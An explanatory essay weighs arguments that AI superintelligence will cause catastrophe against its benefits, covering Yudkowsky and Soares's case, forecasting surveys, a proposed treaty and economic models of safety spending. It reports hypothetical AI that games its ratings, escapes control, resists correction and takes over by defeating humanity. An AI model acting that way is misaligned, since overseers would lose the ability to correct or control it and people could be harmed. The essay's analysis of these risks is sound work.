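# Is AI Catastrophe Certain, and How Should Its Risk Be Weighed Against AI's Benefits?

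## What is predicted, what is promised and how the two can be compared

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it will end in disaster, and about how much good the world would lose by slowing it down for safety. Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, which nobody has built yet. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if any group builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die each day of disease, aging and other causes, and he thinks superintelligence might cure much of what kills them.

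Both claims could be true. Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about everybody dying in one event, while Bostrom is talking about people dying one at a time, as they always have, and their children and grandchildren carrying on.

Americans lean toward worry about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five national surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 64% held that view and 8% thought development was too slow.

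### Sizes of harm

People use the word "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. Suppose an AI system that controls railway signals fails and forty passengers die. Investigators look for the cause, engineers correct the other systems, and the railway reopens. Almost everyone expects AI to cause some accidents of this kind.

Most forecasters of extreme risk use "catastrophe" to mean an event that kills a large share of humanity. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which experts and practiced forecasters estimated long-run dangers, defined it as the death of more than 10% of all people within five years, which today would be over 800 million deaths. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that perhaps nothing in recorded history meets this definition. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of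 the world's people, but over decades. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts deaths from the 1918 influenza at 50 to 100 million, which was roughly 3 to 6% of the people then alive.

Extinction, which the tournament counted as a fall in the human population below 5,000, is larger still. It differs from a catastrophe in more than the number of deaths, because survivors of a catastrophe can rebuild and take precautions against the next one. Grey and Segerie stress that nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors.

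Existential risk covers extinction and also any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list two such losses besides extinction: an irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose all real influence over the future. On their definition, even healthy and prosperous people could have suffered an existential catastrophe if they could never again change the course of their world.

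The estimated risk of "disaster" depends greatly on whether the word means catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on events a few months or years away. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe by 2100, from any cause, and a 1% chance of extinction.

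Some studies use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. Grey and Segerie also use a figure of about 10% of the world's population, but they count people affected rather than killed, so mass unemployment could qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, avoids some of this confusion by asking separately about deaths above 10% of humanity from any source, deaths on that scale directly from AI, and a smaller AI disaster.

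The same problem affects p(doom), the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People differ on what counts as a catastrophe and what period the estimate covers. Someone who says 5% and means extinction by 2050 may agree with someone who says 30% and means any permanent loss of human control, at any date.

The prediction of near-certain disaster rests mainly on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Grey and Segerie distinguish this from misuse, in which a person directs a working system to do harm, and from damage that builds up as societies come to depend on AI.

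### Kinds of benefit

The promised benefits also need sorting, but by how well established they are. A measured benefit has already happened, and someone has counted it. For instance, a hospital might randomly assign half its scans to doctors who use an AI program and half to doctors who do not, then compare how many tumors each group finds.

A forecast benefit is a future benefit stated precisely enough for events to prove the forecast wrong. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, another survey from the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050. That forecast assumed rapid progress in AI, so it is little guide to growth if progress is slow.

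A conjectured benefit is supported by an argument that it could happen, but not by trials or a track record. Cures for all diseases, which Bostrom discusses, are a conjectured benefit, as is his estimate that people might live about 1,400 years. He gets this figure by supposing that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and dividing one by that risk. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show whether medicine could do this or whether AI would bring it about.

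Harms can be sorted in the same way. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 real incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, and these are measured. The tournament's figures are forecasts. Extinction caused by a superintelligence is a conjecture, because the case for it depends on reasoning about a kind of machine that no one has observed. A conjecture may be right, and careful argument can give it considerable support. But a person is using two standards if they dismiss extinction because it has never happened while counting the lives that future cancer cures might save as already lost to regulation, or if they demand clinical trials for the cures while accepting extinction on argument alone.

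### Kinds of restriction

"Slowing AI" can mean several policies with very different downsides. The mildest would let a company sell its product only after meeting some requirement, such as passing a safety test run by outsiders. Governments could apply the requirement only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

A temporary pause stops some kind of work until a set date or until a stated condition holds. The condition matters more than the name, because a pause that lasts until researchers agree that superintelligence is safe could go on for six months or a century.

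Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date that bans building superintelligence, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favor building it eventually, after a very long delay.

Each of these could be broad or narrow. A ban on superintelligence need not affect a program that reads X-rays, and if it doesn't, the program's benefits are no argument against the ban. But if the ban also stopped research that leads to better medical programs, some of the benefits of those programs would count against it.

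### Probability and expected value

Most people in this debate express their uncertainty as a credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability. A traveler who thinks a train is about as likely to be late as a die is to land on six has a credence of roughly 17% that it will be late. That number describes the traveler's belief and may be a poor guide to how often the train is late.

One way to check such numbers is calibration, which measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, she is well calibrated. This check needs many forecasts with known outcomes. Human extinction can happen only once, and no one would be left to check the forecasts afterward, so a forecaster's record on other events, such as elections or wars, has to serve as a substitute.

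Forecasters often begin with a reference class, the set of past cases from which they take a base rate. An insurer pricing a policy for a 19-year-old could use the accident rate of 19-year-old drivers or of all drivers in his town, and the two would give different prices. The choice is harder with AI. One possible class is past inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity. Another is cases where a more capable species spread into the territory of a less capable one, which often fared badly, and neither class is obviously the right one.

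An expected value is the sum of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a safety rule would cost $50 million and prevent an accident that has a one in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people. The rule would prevent 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 expected deaths. The United States government will spend about $10 million to prevent one expected death, a sum economists call the value of a statistical life. The rule is therefore worth about $100 million, twice its cost. If the chance of the accident were one in 10,000, the rule would prevent one expected death and be worth only about $10 million, so the government should drop it.

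The decision depended entirely on the credence, which people cannot agree on in disputes about AI. The method also treats a one-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths as equal to ten certain deaths. Some people reject this and think society should pay extra to avoid the largest disasters.

### Two ways of being wrong

A government deciding whether to allow an AI product does not know for sure whether the product is safe, so it may allow an unsafe product or block a safe one.

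| | Government allows it | Government restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe product** (more good than harm) | People get the benefits | Mistaken restriction: people lose the benefits or get them late |
| **Dangerous product** (more harm than good) | Mistaken permission: people suffer the harm | People escape the harm |

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to approve a program that chooses doses of a cancer drug. If it approves a bad program, patients die, doctors trace the deaths to the program and the regulator faces an inquiry. If it holds back a good one for two years, patients also die, but their families never learn that a better dose was available. Officials are therefore under more pressure to avoid approving a bad program than to avoid delaying a good one, even when both errors kill the same number of people.

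With a fixed amount of evidence, a stricter rule leads to fewer mistaken permissions but more mistaken restrictions. Better testing can reduce both. If the evidence is still inconclusive after testing, the side with the burden of proof loses. A doubtful product therefore stays off the market if the company must prove it safe, but goes on sale if the government must prove it dangerous.

The size of the harm changes how the errors compare. A regulator can withdraw a dosing program that has killed dozens, and a legislature can lift a needless restriction, though neither step brings back the people who died. If permitting a system led to extinction, nobody could correct the mistake. This is a reason to treat superintelligence differently from a dosing program, provided that extinction is a serious possibility.

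### "Possible", "likely" and "certain"

We can show that a disaster is possible by describing a way it could happen that conflicts with nothing we know. Showing that it is likely also requires reasons to expect each step. Sienicki and Sienicki divide one route to extinction into six steps: an AI system does something hazardous, this has serious effects in the world, the effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, civilization suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, so proof that AI would cause severe disruption is not proof that it would cause extinction.

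If a disaster requires six steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all six is about 53%. At 99% per step, it is about 94%. Someone who calls disaster certain must therefore be extremely confident about every step, or else show that so many other routes lead to disaster that blocking one makes little difference. The second argument has merit, because several unlikely routes can together make disaster likely.

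"Certain" can describe catastrophe overall or only catastrophe if superintelligence is built. Yudkowsky and Soares say that superintelligence would kill everyone if someone built it by anything like current methods, but that people can still prevent its creation. Someone who saw a 40% chance that such a machine would be built, and a 95% chance that it would kill everyone if it were, would put the overall risk at 38%.

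Different degrees of confidence can support different policies. A mere possibility of disaster may justify research and safety tests, which cost fairly little, while a likely disaster may justify a long pause. If superintelligence were certain to cause extinction, the promised cures would not count in its favor, because no one would be alive to receive them. Even a low probability may justify a strict policy, since a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive.

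Claims about benefits need the same care. "AI could cure Alzheimer's disease" means that a cure is possible. Anyone who concludes that a five-year pause would kill patients also has to show that the cure is likely, that it would come from the kind of AI the pause covers, and that it would arrive sooner without the pause.

Four positions divide the debate. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that superintelligence built by present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so the world must stop anyone from building it. Others think even a small chance of killing everyone justifies very large sacrifices to reduce it. Skeptics answer that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis and should not guide policy. Bostrom argues that a long delay in building superintelligence would lose more lives than it saved, even if the risk from AI is high. His argument takes a person-affecting view, which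 means judging a choice by its effects on people who exist and not on people who might. He leaves to other work the question of what future generations would lose if humanity went extinct.

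## The case that disaster is nearly certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Nate Soares is its president. Both spent years looking for ways to make a superintelligence safe. They intended their book to contain the full core argument. They answer common questions and objections in a long online supplement that begins with *Resources for Introduction*.

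Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim complete certainty, although their title sounds absolute. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the supplement, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend, they argue, but nobody would call the warning an exaggeration.

Both men have given probabilities. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times reporter recalled that Yudkowsky, at their first meeting, gave a 99.5% chance that AI would kill the reporter. Soares, who posts online as So8res, put the risk above 90% "in our lifetimes" in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any mental work a human can.) His figure covers only misalignment, not misuse. It also allows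 for the chance that people never build AGI, so his estimate of the risk if they do must be at least as high.

### The argument in four steps

The argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers and give it a task, such as predicting the next word of a text. They then run a program that repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the result, instead of writing rules for the system's behavior themselves. The system eventually performs well, but nobody chose the final numbers or can tell what most of them do. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown" rather than crafted.

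Training of this kind acts on behavior, and different goals can produce the same behavior. Suppose a company trains an AI agent to answer customers' questions and rewards it for high ratings. The agent might end up with the goal of helping customers, getting high ratings, or producing phrases that tend to come before high ratings. Any of these goals would produce polite, useful answers during training. The company would discover the difference only when the agent could do something new, such as entering the ratings itself. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore warn, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time may not be 95% nice. Its good behavior is weak evidence of what it would do if it were much smarter and had more options.

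Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy they needed. Their descendants learned chemistry and invented sweeteners that have the taste but almost no energy. Someone watching early humans pick fruit could hardly have predicted diet soda. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to explain why they expect a superintelligence's goals to be about as hard to predict from its training, although critics dispute how closely training resembles evolution.

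The second step is that almost any goal is easier to reach without humans. Nearly every large project benefits from more energy and raw materials, and people use both. People might also switch the AI off or build a second superintelligence that competes with it. An AI could therefore have reason to remove humanity without hating people, just as a company can drain a marsh to build a warehouse without hating the frogs that live there.

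Horses are a possible counterexample because they survived after tractors and cars took over their work. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us* answers that the remaining horses are alive because some humans enjoy having them around. People would be similarly safe if an AI preferred having them around to anything else it could make from the same matter, but nobody knows how to build such an AI.

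Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would do well if a superintelligence cared about them just a little. If it controlled a large part of the universe, even a billionth of its resources might be plenty for us, but "caring about people" can mean many things. An AI might grant every human wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. It might hold humanity forever to the values of the 2020s, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. It might also want to improve us, just as human conservationists, who love nature, might still edit out mosquitoes that kill children if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares think only a few of the many possible kinds of caring would give people a good future, and that an AI is unlikely to acquire one of those by luck.

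Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity might one day learn to build an AI whose single goal is to do what people mean. People would then not have to list every human value and give each a weight. But they think humanity has little chance of building such an AI with systems that nobody understands, while companies race each other.

The third step is that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. It would start inside a computer, but computers connect to banks, laboratories and factories, and to people who will do almost any job for pay. It could also invent technology that its opponents did not know was possible. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine an Aztec soldier watching the first Spanish ships arrive. He might have worried about the ships' size, but he could not have guessed that the strangers had sticks that killed at a distance. In *Resources for Chapter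 6*, a part of the supplement headed "We'd Lose", they discuss why it would be so hard to contain such a system or keep up with it.

Rob Bensinger, who helped edit Soares's post, argued in the discussion below it that human intelligence is easy to surpass. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. Within about 72 hours, it had surpassed what humans had learned about the game in 2,500 years. Bensinger calls this a strong hint but not a proof, since science depends on physical data and Go does not.

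The last step is that alignment, or giving an AI the goals its makers intend, has to work on the first critical try. Engineers normally learn from failure, as when investigations of airplane crashes made later airplanes safer. AI developers can do the same as long as their systems are too weak to defeat humanity. But the first system strong enough to do so will have options that no earlier system had, so tests on earlier systems may not show how it will behave. If its goals are wrong, nobody will be able to correct them and try again.

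The book compares this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but they cannot repair it by hand after launch, and even careful teams have lost probes. On a Future of Life Institute podcast (2025), Soares also drew on computer security, where a defender may close a hundred holes and lose to an attacker who finds one more. One remedy would be an AI that lets people correct it after they discover a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this more important than getting the AI's values exactly right the first time, but they expect it to become harder to keep an AI willing to accept correction as it grows more capable.

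### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they can be this confident about a machine that does not exist because some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details are not.

A lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49 has 13,983,816 possible tickets. It is hard to predict which ticket will win but easy to predict that your neighbor's will lose, and you would be wrong about once in 14 million times. Chess allows a different kind of easy prediction. An amateur who plays Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, cannot foresee its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does. But we can be almost sure that the amateur will lose.

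We can safely predict that a lottery ticket will lose because nearly all outcomes are losing ones, and that Stockfish will win at chess because it is far more skilled than its opponent. The argument about superintelligence uses both kinds of reason: few of the goals an AI might acquire would leave room for people, and an AI with any other goal would defeat them. However, we know a lottery's odds from its rules and Stockfish's strength from its record, while the prediction that a superintelligence would win has to be inferred from the four steps.

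Yudkowsky and Soares are much less confident about timing. In their introduction, quoted in a *Book Review* on the site GreaterWrong, they say they do not know what the headlines about AI will be in two years, or whether humanity has ten years left. The middle of the book tells a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers' control and destroys humanity. *Resources for Part II* says this story is not a prediction. It involves so many choices that it is very unlikely to happen exactly as written, but they think most of the other choices would have led to the same ending. Showing that one event in the story is far-fetched therefore does little to lower their estimate of the risk.

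### Why uncertainty may not be reassuring

Soares argues that people would survive in only a small share of possible outcomes. He rejects the common objection that no one should be 90% sure of anything about superintelligence because people are bad at predicting new technology. He thinks this objection starts from the mistaken assumption that disaster is the outcome requiring unusual circumstances.

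Soares lists what he thinks must go right to avoid disaster. At least one leading developer needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out, without rivals or governments wrecking it. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, mostly without a real AGI to study. The organization that builds AGI first must tell true solutions from false ones under great pressure, while keeping its technology from leaking.

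If there were three such requirements, each with a one-in-three chance of being met, multiplying those chances would give a survival chance of about 4%. Soares warns against taking this calculation literally, because a world competent enough to meet one requirement would be more likely to meet the others, making the true chance of survival higher than the product. He doesn't find this very comforting, because he thinks the world is not competent. He cites the early response to COVID-19, when the US government blocked private testing.

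In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (2023), AI safety researcher Lauro Langosco defends people who put the risk above 90%, though he does not put it that high himself. He distinguishes activities that succeed by default from those that fail by default. Commercial flights succeed by default, since it usually takes several separate failures to cause a crash. A new computer program usually fails the first time someone runs it, and fixing one bug often exposes the next. Our ignorance of the details is no great cause for alarm if building a superintelligence is like flying an airliner, but it makes things worse if building one is like running new code. Likewise, a company whose security engineers do not understand its computers should not feel safer because the engineers might be wrong about the danger.

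Langosco adds that being 90% sure is less extreme than it sounds. A well-calibrated person is wrong about one in ten of the things she is 90% sure of, so she must often change her mind. He also thinks that an estimate of 90% takes little more confidence in one's own reasoning than an estimate of 30%, because a new technology usually has almost no chance of causing extinction, and even 30% is far above that.

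We can check this with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If someone starts at one in a million, she needs evidence that multiplies her odds by about 111,000 to reach 10%, but only by another factor of 81 to go from 10% to 90%. The contrast depends on where she starts, though. From one in 1,000, she reaches 10% by multiplying her odds by 111. Going from 90% to Yudkowsky's 99.5% would take a further factor of 22. Langosco's defense therefore supports Soares's number better than Yudkowsky's.

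Langosco also describes how a person might arrive at a 90% chance of extinction. Nearly every future this person can imagine ends in extinction, so her reasoning alone puts the chance at 99%. But her reasoning is probably wrong somewhere. Most surprises would make matters worse, though a few would help, such as regulation that gives us ten more years or better tools for seeing what happens inside an AI. Each of these is unlikely, but together they might add up to a 10% chance of survival.

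### What would change their minds

Soares said his whole argument would fail if he discovered that humanity was quickly becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. He does not expect a frightening accident to produce that competence, because the pandemic was a warning, he says, and people did not respond well to it.

The first step suggests a second kind of evidence, which engineers would have if they could read an AI's goals from its internal workings and show that those goals would stay the same as it grew more capable. Good behavior alone would not persuade Yudkowsky and Soares, because they expect even a dangerous AI to behave well during training. Partly for this reason, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nobody can test the theory.

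### A worldwide ban

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should ban superintelligence everywhere, because a machine built in one country would kill people in every country. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI governance researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe what such a ban could look like. Their proposal would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep today's safe AI programs.

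The supplement contains a similar plan, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Member countries would promise not to build superintelligence or allow work that brings it materially closer, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Inspectors would monitor any group of connected AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. The book suggests half that limit, and the draft calls its numbers best guesses.

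The limit works by making secret training too slow. At full speed, 16 of these chips would need about 20 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. More efficient methods would shorten training, so the treaty would also restrict some research.

A new international agency would enforce the rules, overseen by a 15-member council with seats for the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips. The drafters think a single superintelligence built by such a country would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that governments might have to bomb a data center if its owners refused to stop.

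The drafters admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and say a final version should exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers and image recognition. They advise against starting with smaller steps that merely keep a shutdown possible, because they fear the danger will not become much clearer before it is too late. In the 2026 conference version of their proposal, Scher and colleagues say the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede the political will does not yet exist.

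### How they differ from people who say 10% to 50%

Many people who worry about AI put the risk between 10% and 50%. They may accept much of the argument but doubt one part. For instance, someone might agree that training gives AI systems unpredictable goals, but expect the first badly misaligned systems to be weak enough for people to catch and correct.

The disagreement affects what seems worth doing. If disaster is 30% likely, there are many ways for things to go well, and better safety tests might make the difference, but if disaster is nearly certain because many separate things will go wrong, fixing one of them accomplishes little. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts MIRI with "incrementalists" in AI safety, who prefer a moderate approach that keeps them on good terms with industry and government. MIRI's leaders think the public would respond better to a blunt warning.

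Soares also rejects the idea that he sees only a small chance of ruin and worries about it because the harm would be so large. He answered "No" to several people who had told him they read his view this way.

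## The case that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies large costs

Unlike Soares, some people argue from a small chance of an enormous loss. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, does not believe AI is almost sure to kill everyone. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that a 1% risk already justifies economically large measures, so nobody needs to believe in a 90% risk before wanting to act.

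The philosopher Richard Chappell puts the point as a challenge. People who dismiss the danger must either be confident that the risk is negligible or think we should ignore a risk that isn't, and Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, finds both positions unreasonable. His argument supports caution and research but doesn't show how much of either. For that, the main source is Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

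### What avoiding a 1% risk is worth

Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, about $10 million in the United States. Economists estimate it mostly from how much money people accept to take small risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a one in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death.

At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 a person. The United States produces about $85,000 a person each year, its gross domestic product (GDP), so removing a 1% risk of extinction would be worth more than a year's GDP. If the danger lay up to 20 years away, Americans could spread the payment over 20 years at $5,000 each a year, or about 6% of GDP.

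A 1% risk is a hundred times larger than the job risk in the example, and the payment people want for bearing a risk may not rise in proportion to its size. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner thought it does not, and guessed that people might ask for nothing to bear an extremely small risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about attempts to stop a particle collider that some people feared would destroy the Earth, rejects adjusting the value of a life to the size of the risk, on the ground that a life is worth the same however likely a person is to lose it.

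Jones also points to the COVID-19 pandemic. The disease killed about 1.3 million Americans, and he puts its mortality rate at around 0.3%. The country lost nearly 4% of its GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. Jones treats this loss as what Americans gave up to limit the deaths, and reasons that they should be willing to give up at least as much to avoid a larger risk from AI.

He admits that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. He and two colleagues had earlier estimated that avoiding the pandemic altogether would have been worth 28% of GDP, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%, so 4% may have been too low. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubts the comparison with the pandemic, when people could count the deaths and knew what the precautions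 cost. He says that an AI catastrophe is more speculative and that it is less clear what spending to prevent one would achieve. He suggests comparing AI with climate change, on which the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

The 1% figure is an assumption. Jones considers it conservative because AI researchers in a large survey gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. But skeptics deny that anyone has grounds for such numbers.

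### A rule for spending

The $100,000 is what people should pay to remove the whole risk, but money spent on safety would probably remove only part of it. Jones therefore compares the benefit of the last dollar spent on safety with that of the last dollar spent on everything else.

Suppose every American already pays $1,000 toward AI safety and a 1% risk remains. Raising the payment by 1% would cost each person $10. Jones thinks it plausible that 1% more spending would shrink the risk by at least 0.01%, from 1% to 0.9999%. A reduction of that size would lower each person's chance of dying by one in a million, which is worth $10 if a life is valued at $10 million. This equals the extra cost, so $1,000 is the right payment. People paying less would gain by paying more.

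Jones writes the same rule for any set of inputs:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

- **s** is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, which leaves 1 − s for consumption.
- **Effectiveness** is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Economists call this an elasticity.
- **Risk** is the chance of extinction at that level of spending.
- **Value of life** is what a person's remaining life is worth, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, and $10 million ÷ $56,000 is about 180.

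With Jones's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which is the $1,000 payment as a share of $56,000. In an economy of about $31 trillion, 1.8% is roughly $550 billion. Because the rule multiplies its inputs, someone who estimates the risk at 0.1% and accepts the other two numbers should pay only $100.

### The full model

The simple rule treats effectiveness as fixed. In Jones's full model, each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and some risk remains however much people spend. His baseline is a 1% chance of extinction about ten years from now, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half:

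remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ⁿ

where n is the number of years' worth of GDP spent. One year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

Jones calculates that the best policy at these values is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade. If the starting risk is only 0.5%, the answer falls to 8.3%. He also varies the other assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
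|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Every row except the last counts only people who are alive now, so someone who did not care whether humanity continued after their own death would get the same results in those rows. The last row adds one future population the size of today's, which is far fewer people than the trillions some philosophers count.

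Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million Monte Carlo simulations with values drawn at random, including a starting risk between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. With a starting risk of 0.1% and everything else at baseline, the best choice is to spend nothing.

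These results look too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. He values removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, after allowing for people being ten years older when the danger arrives. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. His model appears to include the benefit of ten years of safety spending but the cost of only one.

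A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75% is worth $25,000 a person (0.25% × $10 million), but it would take a year's GDP, or $85,000 a person. With all ten years' costs included, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend in the baseline case would be zero.

This doesn't refute the general argument, because Jones's baseline pessimistically assumes that spending the whole output of the United States for a year would remove just a quarter of the risk. But the case for spending does depend on finding cheaper ways to reduce the risk.

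Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that a small risk justifies a large payment. They calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even if the risk is as low as the computer scientist Yann LeCun estimates, which is at the bottom of the range among AI experts. However, they compare risky AI with AI that is certain to turn out well, so the 10% is what society should give up for complete safety, which research may be unable to deliver.

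### The argument from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that the case for preventing disasters does not depend on longtermism, the view that we should be particularly concerned with how humanity's long-term future goes. Some longtermists argue that extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent vast numbers of future people from living. Shulman and Thornley object that a government acting on this belief would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in the risk, and voters would remove it from office. Cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to judge safety rules, avoids this problem.

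Their list covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater, and research on AI safety. They expect the full list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

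With a world population of under 9 billion, each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such an event. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, which gives a total benefit of $1.27 trillion. They then discount this by 7% a year for ten years, because governments value later benefits less than immediate ones. That leaves $646 billion, well above the $400 billion cost. About $517 billion of that benefit would go to Americans alive today.

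Most of these choices understate the benefits. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost even with the other cautious assumptions.

Most of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemize is for pandemics, though, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The total could therefore be well worth its cost even if the AI work achieved nothing. By the same cautious method, the $10 billion alone would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

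Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, although they rely on an estimate for 2020. Jones attributes low spending to competition between AI companies. Each company reasons that if it slows down, its rivals will continue and the danger will remain, so it may as well keep going.

### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Critics sometimes say that such arguments let a tiny probability of a vast loss determine everything we do. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks the chance of this is one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is still 100 happy days, and the money in his wallet is worth only one, so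 he hands it over.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour moves the scene to a pub and makes the stakes human extinction. A stranger tells Pascal's descendant that a plague will kill everyone unless he buys the stranger a pint, because the brewery is also developing the vaccine and cannot pay its electricity bill. The descendant puts the chance that this is true at one in a quadrillion. Since ten quadrillion people might live in the future, buying the pint would save ten lives in expectation, so he buys it.

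Unlike the mugger's offer, Jones's calculation caps the loss. Each person considers only their own life, valued at $10 million, so they would pay a millionth of a cent for a one in a quadrillion chance of saving it. The mugger can always make up for being less believable by promising more, but a smaller risk of extinction justifies only a smaller payment, and in Jones's full model it soon justifies none.

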